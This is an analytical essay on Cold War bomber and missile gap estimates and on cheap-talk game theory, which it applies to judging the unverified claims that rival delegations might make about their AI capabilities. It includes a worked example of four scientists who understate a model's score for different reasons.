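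Ed Proctor's economists at the CIA knew from studying other Soviet industries that serial numbers reveal how a factory organises its output. Photographs showed the numbers on some of the Bisons' tails, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory therefore seemed to be building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation depended on batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew, but much of that consisted of assumptions about shifts, efficiency and Soviet aims.

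The strongest evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In its history of the programme, the CIA (1992) reports that U-2s made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956, when the Air Force estimated that the country had almost 100 Bisons. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The White House then refused the Air Force's requests for extra B-52 bombers.

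The controversy outlasted these photographs, although the agency's history treats them as the end of it. American estimates stayed too high until the end of 1957, and Kaplan thinks the two sides were deadlocked until Soviet missiles gave them something else to worry about. Secrecy was partly responsible. In November 1956 the CIA began issuing lower production figures without revealing that they came from the U-2, whose existence it could not admit. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save it. They couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the evidence, and neither did many of the CIA's own analysts.

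By April 1958 the agencies thought that Soviet factories had built about 85 Bisons and 50 to 60 Bears, and that 100 to 125 of these were in service. Bison production had peaked at three or four a month, whereas the Air Force had expected 13. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total. It did have about 900 medium jet bombers called Badgers, but these were best suited to targets in Europe and Asia and could reach much of the United States only on one-way missions.

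### Khrushchev's missiles

The missile scare began with two real Soviet achievements, a successful ICBM test announced in August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Within weeks, American analysts were forecasting 500 operational Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash programme, though they had no solid evidence for the number. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had taken its discredited forecast of 500 bombers and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". That is his interpretation, but the same beliefs about Soviet aims certainly lay behind both forecasts.

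Soviet statements had exaggerated the missile programme since early 1957. On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, went further and announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history appears in Bird and Bird, found that the agency accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that when his son asked why he was doing this, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

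Khrushchev's first ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed a lot of supporting equipment. In a 1968 review of the affair, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz wrote that the agency eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a few and keep working on better designs. If that dating is right, Khrushchev announced mass production of a missile that his government had already decided not to deploy in large numbers.

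Analysts counted missiles in the earliest forecasts, but from February 1960 they mostly counted launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one.

| When analysts made the forecast | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | No separate figure; 500 by the end of 1961 in a crash programme | 500 (by the end of 1962) |
| December 1957 | 500, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | No separate figure |
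| 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200; Air Force 185 | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy about 50; Air Force about 200; CIA in between | Army and Navy 200; CIA 400; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; Air Force 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 in place at that date | No separate figure |
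| Later CIA count of actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The table has no row for 1959 because the analysts held back that year's estimate until February 1960 while they searched for signs of deployment. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s.

### Looking for missiles that were not there

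The first reason to doubt the missile gap was the small number of Soviet tests. By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM launches, and then the tests stopped for a while. CIA analysts thought the Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile was ready for use.

Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, pointed out that a force of hundreds was hard to reconcile with six tests. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He inferred that the CIA had missed most of the tests, and he and Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, took this argument to the agency's director, Allen Dulles. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Over the following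 months, Dulles's staff reluctantly accepted that the forecast was wrong. Lanphier's company stood to gain from a large Soviet force, but his reasoning was sound until he inferred that the CIA had missed tests.

In early 1960, according to the CIA's U-2 history, the Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles. The Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any, because nobody could find one. That spring, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, rated four sites as possible and rated none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that deploying 500 missiles would have required hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. That many workers would have been very hard to hide.

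The Air Force could still answer that the missiles were somewhere the U-2 hadn't flown. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that it could make this argument as long as any territory remained unphotographed. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, went further and suggested that the Russians had hidden ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If this were so, even photographs that showed no missiles would not be evidence against the officers' claim.

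The search for Soviet missile sites nearly failed on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 whose route would have taken it over a suspected site at Plesetsk in the north. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union then ended. That August, the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that many of the suspected sites were not missile sites or were only just under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, had also told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone did not convince the analysts, but it supported what they were beginning to see in the satellite photographs.

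On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 missile launchers. The Air Force still dissented, predicting that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap. The corrected estimate was still at least two and a half times too high.

Sources give the true figure as either two or four. The Arms Control Association counts two missiles deployed by the end of 1960, the first of which went on duty that January. Parkinson and Potter count four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and Day also gives four, without a date. The difference in dates doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the count of four launchers in mid-1960 is earlier than the count of two missiles. Most likely the lower figure counts missiles ready for use and the higher one includes launchers that had no missile on duty, but neither source breaks down its count. Either way,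 there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap.

### Why the estimates were too high

The analysts knew they had little evidence. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, drafted a note describing the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had no choice because the threat was so important.

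Missing data can explain why the forecasts were uncertain, but not why every joint forecast by the agencies was too high, since forecasters who only lacked data should sometimes guess too low. The tendency to overestimate also began before either gap. Verrier, in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, compared American assessments of Soviet jet fighters from 1945 to 1953 with production records from Russian sources, and found that the assessments were too high.

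Khrushchev's bluff contributed less to the missile gap than its fame suggests. The forecast of 500 missiles came more than a year before he claimed mass production, and forecasts fell in the two years after his claim. Earlier Soviet boasting may have helped create the first estimates, but so did the missile test and Sputnik, which were real. The bluff's main effect was probably to delay the correction of those estimates. An analyst who couldn't find any missiles had to weigh that against a head of government's claim that they were coming off the production line.

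The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet strength, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one, and the Air Force would operate most of it. Its estimates were usually the highest, while those of the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, were the lowest. This doesn't prove that anyone lied. Air Force officers may have believed their figures, and the Arms Control Association considers it hard to draw firm conclusions about their motives.

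The Army and the Navy made the closest forecasts, but they too had an interest in the outcome. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their low figures seriously, partly because the two services would gain if the Soviet threat was small. The Navy also had a poor record, because the head of its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb. These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they led people to dismiss the best forecast available.

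Politicians also used the gap for their own purposes. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy repeatedly warned that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles, and Day shows that Dulles had briefed him on the subject in July. The briefing doesn't show that Kennedy knew the gap was false, because the official forecast at the time still predicted that the Soviet Union would have at least 140 launchers by the following summer.

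That forecast is also the best evidence that institutional interest was not the main cause. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range the agencies had agreed on. Even the bottom of that range was 35 times the true number. The CIA supported the range, although it had no missile force of its own to pay for.

The agencies all assumed that Moscow would want enough missiles to destroy American bomber bases in a surprise attack, and would therefore deploy its first workable ICBM widely. Until January 1960 they also told Congress mainly how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. Critics then compared this maximum with the number the United States planned to build, so a gap could appear even between two countries with identical programmes. Stoertz adds that the estimators had decided not to treat the absence of firm evidence of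 deployment as evidence that there was none. That was sensible in 1957, when they could see very little of the country, but it became less sensible with each year they searched.

British estimates offer a way to test this explanation. Between 1957 and 1961, British intelligence worked from raw material very similar to the Americans', some of it probably identical, and heard the same boasts from Khrushchev, but its estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme were more accurate. Missing data and Soviet bluff can't account for the difference, because both countries faced them. British analysts seem to have done better mainly because they started from different assumptions.

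The comparison can't fully separate assumptions from interests, because Britain was not building ICBMs, so its armed forces had less at stake in the answer. The British were also not better at everything, since their estimates of shorter-range Soviet missiles, the kind that could reach Britain, were relatively poor for most of the same period.

Nobody can say exactly how much each of the four causes contributed, but they contributed in different ways. The lack of data allowed a large error, and shared assumptions about Soviet aims account for most of its size. The Air Force's interests help explain why its figures for later years were so much higher than everyone else's and why it was the last to give them up. Khrushchev's claims made the high estimates easier to believe.

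### What the bluff gained and cost

For about four years, many Americans believed in Soviet missile power, as Khrushchev had told his son he wanted. It is much less clear how he could use that belief. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, which would have weakened their position in Berlin. NATO held together, and he let the deadline pass. The bluff may have made Washington more cautious in other ways, but nobody can show that it prevented an attack.

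The harm to the Soviet Union is easier to see, though the bluff did not cause all of it. After 1957 the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Sputnik and the ICBM test would have caused some of this even if Khrushchev had kept quiet. But his boasts helped the Americans who wanted the largest programme, and the United States could build missiles faster than the Soviet Union could. By the time the Soviet Union had 38 launchers, in mid-1962, the Americans were well ahead and knew it. They had also corrected their estimate of Soviet missile strength in September 1961, as a second crisis over Berlin was coming to a head and an inflated reputation would have been most useful to Khrushchev.

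He couldn't easily have changed course. To calm the Americans, he would have had to show them how few missiles he had, and that would have destroyed the deterrent effect he wanted.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with AI is weakest where it concerns scientists, because the two gaps offer little evidence of what researchers will claim in front of other researchers. Khrushchev made his claims as a politician, in speeches, and no colleague could ask him how many missiles had passed their tests. Soviet missile engineers did not meet American ones to describe their work.

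AI capability is also a different kind of thing to estimate than a missile force. A 1950s ICBM needed a fixed launch site, which probably had to be near a railway, so two governments could agree on what "four launchers" meant. AI capability is a level of performance across many tasks, and a developer can copy a finished model to another building in minutes. People who describe one country as months ahead in AI rarely say which tasks they mean. Photographs can't show how well an unreleased model reasons, so the closest equivalent to Corona would be a test of that model, which the developer would have to permit.

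Outsiders can now examine a rival's technology more directly. When the CIA's scientists began to reconstruct the SS-6 from radar and radio signals, no American had ever seen a Soviet missile. Today a researcher in Beijing or California can use many of the other country's AI models on the day they come out. The uncertainty is about how far the unreleased models exceed the public ones, and analysts could easily repeat the old mistakes when they estimate this. They may ask what the rival would want, assume that the rival has built it, and treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good security.

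Inlow's calculation suggests a way to avoid that. Before they search, the members of a joint inquiry could write down what a much stronger hidden system would require, such as a certain amount of computing power or a large purchase of chips. They could also agree how long to search without finding these signs before lowering their estimate. Any forecast they publish should separate what a country could build from what it probably will build, and should compare only equivalent figures. The treatment of the Navy's figures is a reason to examine the evidence behind an estimate even when its author has an obvious motive.

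If one delegation in a joint inquiry lowers its estimate of the other's AI systems because of secret intelligence, its partners will have no way to judge the new figure, just as Congress had none in November 1956. The inquiry would do better to record that the delegation has changed its mind than to adopt the new figure. It should also be free to give no figure where the evidence is as thin as Kent's was.

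## When an interested party's unverified word carries information

Members of a joint inquiry will hear many claims they can't check. There is a serious argument for ignoring them all, and game theorists who study cheap talk have worked out when that argument holds or fails.

### The case for ignoring the words

The sceptic's argument has three premises. The speaker wants the listener to hold the same belief whatever the truth is. A false statement takes no more effort and brings no more penalty than a true one. The listener knows both of these facts. The sceptic concludes that the listener learns nothing from the speaker's words.

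Fearon likewise concluded that if fierce announcements always served speakers better than mild ones, or the reverse, every speaker would make the same kind. Listeners then couldn't distinguish an honest speaker's true statement from a dishonest speaker's false one.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate the argument with a job applicant whose employer can't observe her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it however able she is, her claim to be able tells him nothing. But if a job beyond her ability would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie and he can ask her. She faces no penalty for the lie itself in either case, but in the second his mistake would hurt her as well.

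Even where honest talk is possible, the listener may refuse to take it seriously. If he ignores everything the speaker says, she may as well speak at random, and if she does, he is right to ignore her. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. One always exists, but Farrell and Rabin find it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In their view, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

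### When the listener is unsure of the motive

A listener often does not know what the speaker wants, and this affects how much he can learn from the speaker's word. Suppose he thinks a rival's model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that one speaker in five always tells the truth while the other four always say "strong". If he hears "strong", he should raise his estimate that the model is strong from 50 to only 56 per cent, because four in five speakers would say so even if it were weak. If he hears "weak", he can be certain that the model is weak, because only an honest speaker would say it.

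This is the familiar rule that people can be believed when they speak against their own interest, but the listener has to know what that interest is. Suppose instead that two of the four dishonest speakers always say "strong" and the other two always say "weak". Either answer now leaves the listener only 60 per cent confident that it is true. An admission of weakness that would have settled the matter is now only slight evidence, although the share of honest speakers hasn't changed. With AI, a listener often can't tell which way a speaker would lie, since the same speaker may want to seem strong to deter a general and weak to placate an export-control official.

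### Partly shared interests

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied speakers who want to mislead the listener only a little. A laboratory director might want a rival to think her model is somewhat better than it is, but fear that a large exaggeration would start a race.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT teaching notes, gives a simple version of their model. Capability lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The listener estimates it, and his loss is the square of his error. The speaker's loss is the square of the gap between his estimate and a target above the truth. If her upward bias is 0.1 and her system's capability is 0.5, she most wants him to estimate 0.6.

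He can't believe exact figures. If he took her at her word, she would add 0.1. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin point out that this rules out only precise statements. Suppose she can say just two things, "below *x*" and "above *x*". His best estimate is the middle of whichever range she names, which is *x*/2 for the lower one and (1 + *x*)/2 for the upper one. For honesty to hold on both sides of the line, a speaker exactly at *x* must not care which she says. Her target, *x* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between his two possible estimates:

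*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 0.25

This gives *x* = 0.3. "Below 0.3" leads him to estimate 0.15, and "above 0.3" leads him to estimate 0.65. A speaker at 0.2 would like him to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. She therefore truthfully says "below", because saying "above" would exaggerate by more than she wants.

With this bias, she can credibly report only which of two ranges the value falls in. She can credibly distinguish three ranges only if the bias is below one-twelfth (about 0.083). With a bias of 0.05, for example, the dividing lines fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. When there are only two ranges, the line between them is at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it moves down as the bias grows and reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. Her report then carries no information, as the sceptic claimed, because no values are left below the line.

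At a bias of 0.1, even one coarse statement cuts the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The speaker gains equally, because her average loss is the listener's plus a fixed amount.

If this speaker says her system is at 0.73, the listener should conclude only that it is above 0.3. An inquiry that asks each side to place itself in one of two or three broad bands may therefore learn as much as one that asks for a figure. When speakers want their systems to seem stronger than they are, each band should be wider than the one below it, so speakers can be more precise about weak systems than about strong ones. If a speaker instead wants her system to seem weaker by 0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.7.

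Nobody can measure a real scientist's bias to one decimal place. A listener who assumes a bias of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3 will believe a claim that he should ignore.

### One statement for two audiences

A speaker may want to mislead two audiences in different directions. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that this can make her more believable. Suppose a country wants to seem strong to a rival's defence ministry, to deter it, and weak to the rival's export-control agency, to reassure it. The invented numbers below show what the country gains when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

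| The truth | Defence ministry | Export-control agency | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country is strong | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| The country is weak | −2 | 4 | 2 |

A weak country speaking only to the ministry would gain 2 by claiming to be strong, so the ministry can't believe that claim. A strong country speaking only to the agency would gain 3 by claiming to be weak, so the agency can't believe that claim either. A public statement gives both audiences the same claim. A lie that helps with one audience then does more harm with the other, and either type of country does better by 2 if it is honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In their model, a public claim can be credible only if neither type of country would do better overall by lying to both audiences.

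The result depends heavily on the numbers. If tighter controls reduced a strong country's payoff by 7 instead of 3, its total payoff from honesty would fall to −2. It would then claim to be weak, and neither audience could learn anything from the public statement.

Opposed audiences give a country a reason to be honest only if its stakes depend on the truth. Suppose they don't, so that seeming strong to the ministry is always worth *D* and seeming weak to the agency is always worth *R*. Honesty then brings a strong country *D* − *R* and a weak one *R* − *D*. If *D* and *R* differ, one of these totals is negative, and a country in that position does better by lying. If they are equal, the country gains nothing either way. The stakes might depend on the truth if a weak country needs foreign chips more than a strong one does, or if a weak country's bluff would deter the ministry only briefly.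 A listener who hopes that two audiences will keep a speaker honest should look for a difference of this kind.

One objection is that two agencies of the same rival government share what they hear. Sharing alone does no harm to a public statement, which both hear anyway, though it may make a private remark to one agency effectively public. But Farrell and Gibbons also assume that one audience's actions don't affect the other's choice. In a real government, an alarmed defence ministry may press the export-control agency for tougher controls, which could turn the −3 into −7. The numbers should therefore reflect the gains and losses from the whole government's response, which a foreign speaker may not know.

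A country may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose the cautious ministry takes silence to mean the country is strong, while the agency takes it to mean the country is weak. In the first example, silence would then be worth 5 to a strong country and 4 to a weak one, whereas honesty is worth 2 to either. Saddam Hussein attempted something similar by being ambiguous about his weapons. Agencies that share information have an advantage here, because they can agree on one interpretation of silence and stop the country from benefiting from both.

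Adding a second audience can also end honesty that was possible in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that if everything said in treaty negotiations were published, only posturing might be left. Likewise, a scientist who would speak frankly to foreign colleagues may stop if her company's investors will read the transcript. An inquiry should therefore consider who else would be listening when it decides whether to hold a session in public.

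In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, paying them for the points they earned. A sender learned which of two states was true and sent a message either to one receiver or publicly to two. In the mutual-discipline game, if both receivers believed a public message, the sender earned 30 points for a truth and 20 for a lie. Senders told the truth 94 per cent of the time in public, but only 43 and 62.5 per cent of the time in the two private versions. Messages unrelated to the true state would have been accurate about half the time.

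The receivers did less well. In another game, the sender had a reason to mislead one receiver but a bigger reason to be honest with the other. Senders told the truth 92 per cent of the time, yet the receiver they had reason to mislead acted on the message only 17 per cent of the time. These receivers seem to have considered their own conflict with the sender and forgotten about the other receiver. Such mistakes tended to shrink with practice, but the players could see everyone's payoffs on a screen, whereas members of an inquiry have to guess them. They could easily make the same mistake and dismiss a foreign company's public statement because the company's interests conflict with theirs, without asking who else would be misled if the statement were false.

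### Comparative claims

The slides *Comparative Cheap Talk* give the example of a professor recommending several students. Nobody will believe her if she says they will all win Nobel prizes, but a reader may believe her if she says student A is better than student B. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) explains why comparisons can be credible even when the speaker wants to look as good as possible whatever the truth.

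Suppose a laboratory's abilities in coding and biology are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The laboratory wants high estimates of both, so its claim "we are strong" is not credible. If it says "we are better at coding than at biology", the listener should estimate two-thirds for coding and one-third for biology. The opposite claim would reverse the estimates but leave their total at 1. Because the laboratory cares equally about both estimates, it has no reason to lie about which ability is greater.

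The laboratory's claims can still carry information if it is known to prefer one subject, but their meaning changes. Suppose the laboratory cares four times as much about coding as about biology, a ratio that Chakraborty and Harbaugh use in an example about a news network. By their method, a claim that favours coding should raise the listener's estimate of coding only from 0.50 to 0.56 and lower his estimate of biology to 0.26. A claim that favours biology should raise the biology estimate to 0.74 and lower the coding estimate only to 0.44. Because the listener gives little credit for praise of coding, the laboratory has no reason to lie.

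A laboratory's comparison of its own abilities may carry no information if it wants to hide one of them. For example, it might want to look good at coding but poor at biology, because officials worry about biological weapons. It would then say it was "better at coding than at biology" whether or not that was true, so the statement deserves no weight. If it cares equally about the two aims, the credible statements are "strong at both" and "weak at both", since each helps one aim and hurts the other. An inquiry should therefore ask whether the speaker would want a high estimate of both abilities before it gives weight to a comparison.

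Rivals can use the same method when they discuss what they would fight for. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) begins with John F. Kennedy telling Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961 that "We are not now talking about Laos". By conceding that Laos mattered less, Kennedy could make his firmness over Berlin more believable. In Trager's numerical example, the listening state initially sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival would fight over each of two issues. If the rival says that only one is worth a war, the listener can be certain that it would fight over that one. If the rival says that both are worth a war, the chance that it would fight over both rises only from 36 to 69 per cent, because a state that would fight over neither says the same thing. Trager's subject is resolve rather than capability, but a selective claim is stronger evidence than a boast about everything in both settings.

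A speaker who always wants the same outcome can also become credible by making her favourite message less reliable. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, imagine a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be it. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1, and 0 if he adopts neither. He needs at least 75 per cent confidence to adopt either. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also one-third of the time when reform 1 is good. Its recommendation of reform 2 is therefore right three times in four, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between adopting it and adopting neither, and he adopts it half the time. Its recommendation of reform 1 is always right, so he always adopts it. The think tank can expect 1 from either recommendation, so it has no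 reason to change its advice.

The laboratory that compares coding with biology tells the truth only because it is exactly indifferent between the two sentences. If it secretly cares even slightly more about coding than the listener supposes, it will favour coding every time. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that this kind of persuasion is generally impossible when the speaker's preferences don't depend on the truth and include small private quirks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown that comparisons can still be informative despite some doubt about those preferences, for instance if the listener is almost sure what they are, but a foreign delegation will rarely be that sure.

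Comparisons are more robust if the speaker cares at least a little about the truth. The countries in Trager's model do, because a country that would fight for only one of the two issues does strictly better by saying so. In his example, it can expect 45 from admitting this and about 39 from claiming to care about both. Barton shows that, when there are only two possible states of the world, a slight dislike of lying or some concern for the listener can be enough to preserve many of the fragile equilibria. With more than two states, this doesn't always work. Kuzmics and his co-authors (2025) found that, in the two-state case, the speaker can always get her best outcome from some equilibrium that survives when her preferences depend slightly on the truth. An inquiry has some reason to believe a ranking from a scientist who would be embarrassed to get it wrong, and less reason to believe one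 from a spokesman who wouldn't be.

Comparisons can also mislead when the listener can reject every option. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che and colleagues study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best but is more eager than the decision-maker to see one chosen. The adviser's recommendations lean towards options the decision-maker is likely to accept. If asked which of its systems would be most worth testing, a developer that badly wants an inquiry to go ahead may name the one that already interests the other delegation.

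### When lying costs something

The sceptic also assumes that lying is no harder or riskier than telling the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives several reasons why it might be. A later audit may expose the lie and bring a penalty, falsifying records takes work, and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it.

Even with such penalties, Kartik finds that nearly everyone exaggerates and the listener corrects for it. Suppose the earlier speaker, with a bias of 0.1, also incurs a penalty equal to the square of her exaggeration. In the kind of equilibrium Kartik studies, if her system is at 0.36, she reports about 0.46. The listener expects this and correctly concludes that the system is at 0.36, so she incurs the penalty without misleading him. But if she reported the true 0.36, he would conclude that her system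 was at about 0.26.

Without the penalty, she could credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The penalty lets the listener work out the exact capability of most speakers, except near the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. In this example, speakers above about 0.86 all report the maximum, so he can't tell the best system from a very good one. A heavier penalty reduces the exaggeration, while a very light one leads many more speakers to report the maximum.

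A scientist who is new to an inquiry and comes from a frank institution will make her country look weaker than it is if she reports her actual results to people used to exaggeration, because they will discount her figures. The inquiry would benefit from learning how each participant's institution normally reports results before it compares their figures.

The penalties for overstating and understating capabilities also differ. A company that exaggerates to investors may face legal trouble, but it probably risks little by being modest at a meeting of foreign scientists. How a listener should adjust for a speaker's claims therefore depends on which lies carry penalties for that speaker. Arrangements for checking evidence, and panels that include experts with opposed interests, can make both overstatement and understatement riskier.

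People who expect to meet again have another reason to be honest. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) presents diplomacy as cheap talk in a game without end, in which a reputation for honesty makes honest communication possible. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, in the near future. Suppose a lie today would gain a delegation 5, but being caught would lose it credibility worth 20 at future meetings. Lying is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in four. If nobody will ever learn the truth, future meetings give the delegation no reason to be honest today.

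A long record of honesty is weaker evidence when the stakes suddenly rise. If a lie would gain a delegation more than its reputation is worth, the delegation would tell it even if it were sure to be caught. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that people become credible by providing accurate and valuable information over time, and that they sometimes benefit from using that credibility to deceive. A delegation that has been right about chip supplies and public test scores for six years has earned some trust on those subjects. It has earned less on whether its country has a secret system that could change the military balance, because it may never have had so much to gain from a lie.

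*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated cheap talk in which the listener privately knows how far the two sides' interests conflict. When the conflict could be large, the stakes rise over time. A joint inquiry could copy this by starting with modest questions whose answers will become public within months. Both delegations would then have some record to judge each other by before they reached a more important question, though Sobel's warning would still apply that a delegation may earn trust with honest answers and later use it to deceive.

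### Which sentences deserve weight

The table applies these results to sentences an AI inquiry might hear. "Weight" means how far a sentence should move the listener's estimate before anyone has checked it.

| Sentence | Weight | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best model is extremely capable" | Almost none from a speaker who always wants to seem strong | Whether a false boast would cost the speaker anything |
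| "We are in the lowest band on this task" | A good deal | The listener is confident that the speaker wants to seem strong |
| "It scores 73 out of 100" | No more than a broad band, if lying is free | How large the speaker's bias is |
| "We are better at coding than at biology" | Some | The speaker wants high estimates of both and has some reason to care about the truth |
| "We are strong at both" | Little, but more if the speaker would rather hide one of them | Which abilities attract controls |
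| A public claim that pleases one audience and alarms another | Some | The speaker's stakes differ according to whether the claim is true |
| "You can test it when we release it in March" | More than the same claim without a date | The release is likely, and a false claim would cost the speaker more than it gains |

Jack Shanahan reported hearing Chinese participants say they know they are not at parity in some areas, a remark that is hard to place in the table. It would deserve considerable weight if the speakers mainly wanted to deter the United States, but very little if they mainly wanted Washington to relax. It is also vague about which areas. An inquiry could learn more by asking the same people where China is furthest behind and where it is closest to parity. They could still slant their answers, but they could no longer give the same reassuring reply about everything.

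## Lying, biased judgement and not knowing

Cheap-talk theory assumes that speakers know the truth and choose what to say about it, but scientists may be wrong about their own systems or not be free to describe them. An inquiry that finds a false figure therefore still has to work out why the scientist gave it.

### Four scientists who give the same figure

The invented laboratory described earlier has an unreleased model that completes 60 of 100 hard programming tasks and a public model that completes 35. Four of its staff attend different meetings abroad, and each tells the foreign participants that the laboratory's best system completes 35.

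The engineer has seen the score of 60. She says 35 because she wants the rival government to relax its export controls, so she is lying.

The research director has also seen the score of 60, but she dreads a race and would like the model to be weaker. She looked harder for flaws in the test than she would have if the score had pleased her, and found that some of the questions had been on the internet before the model was trained. She threw out those questions, then several others for weaker reasons, and rescored the rest. That gave her 35, which she now believes.

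The policy adviser has never heard of the unreleased model because nobody at the laboratory told him. The tester knows about it, but his contract lets him quote only published scores and forbids him to hint that it exists.

Three of the four have understated their country's capabilities, although the tester would probably have preferred to say that he could discuss only public models. The adviser has not understated anything, because his claim matches his evidence. The table shows how an investigator with full access could tell the four apart.

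| Speaker | What private records would show | Likely response if a colleague openly presented the score of 60 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (lying) | Her own plans rely on 60 | She drops the claim or finds an excuse | Tests that others can run, and a penalty for false claims |
| Director (biased) | Her notes say 35 and give her reasons | She argues that the test is flawed | Agreeing how to score the test before anyone sees results |
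| Adviser (uninformed) | He never had access | He is surprised and quickly changes his mind | Hearing from people who have access |
| Tester (forbidden) | He knew of the 60 and had signed a limit on what he could say | He confirms it if the rule now allows him to | Permission from whoever made the rule |

The wrong remedy can do harm. A penalty for false claims might deter the engineer, but it would punish the adviser for trusting his colleagues and lead others like him to say nothing. Better access would help the adviser but not the director, who has already seen everything.

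A foreign inquiry will seldom see private records, and the engineer can make the same argument about leaked questions as the director. Paying people for accuracy is another way to tell lying from bias, at least in a laboratory. Someone who is lying should answer more accurately if she is paid to and nobody on her side will find out. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) describes experiments, the first with participants from a major accounting firm, in which people's judgements favoured the party they were affiliated with. The bias remained when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said.

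### How a wish becomes a judgement

The director's error is motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, sometimes combine these into new theories, and accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer.

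Someone who wants to believe he will do well at university, for example, may remember his good marks more readily than his bad ones and then work out why his personality suits academic life. Each step looks reasonable to him. He doesn't notice that he has used only part of what he knows, or that he might have argued the opposite equally well if he had wanted to believe it.

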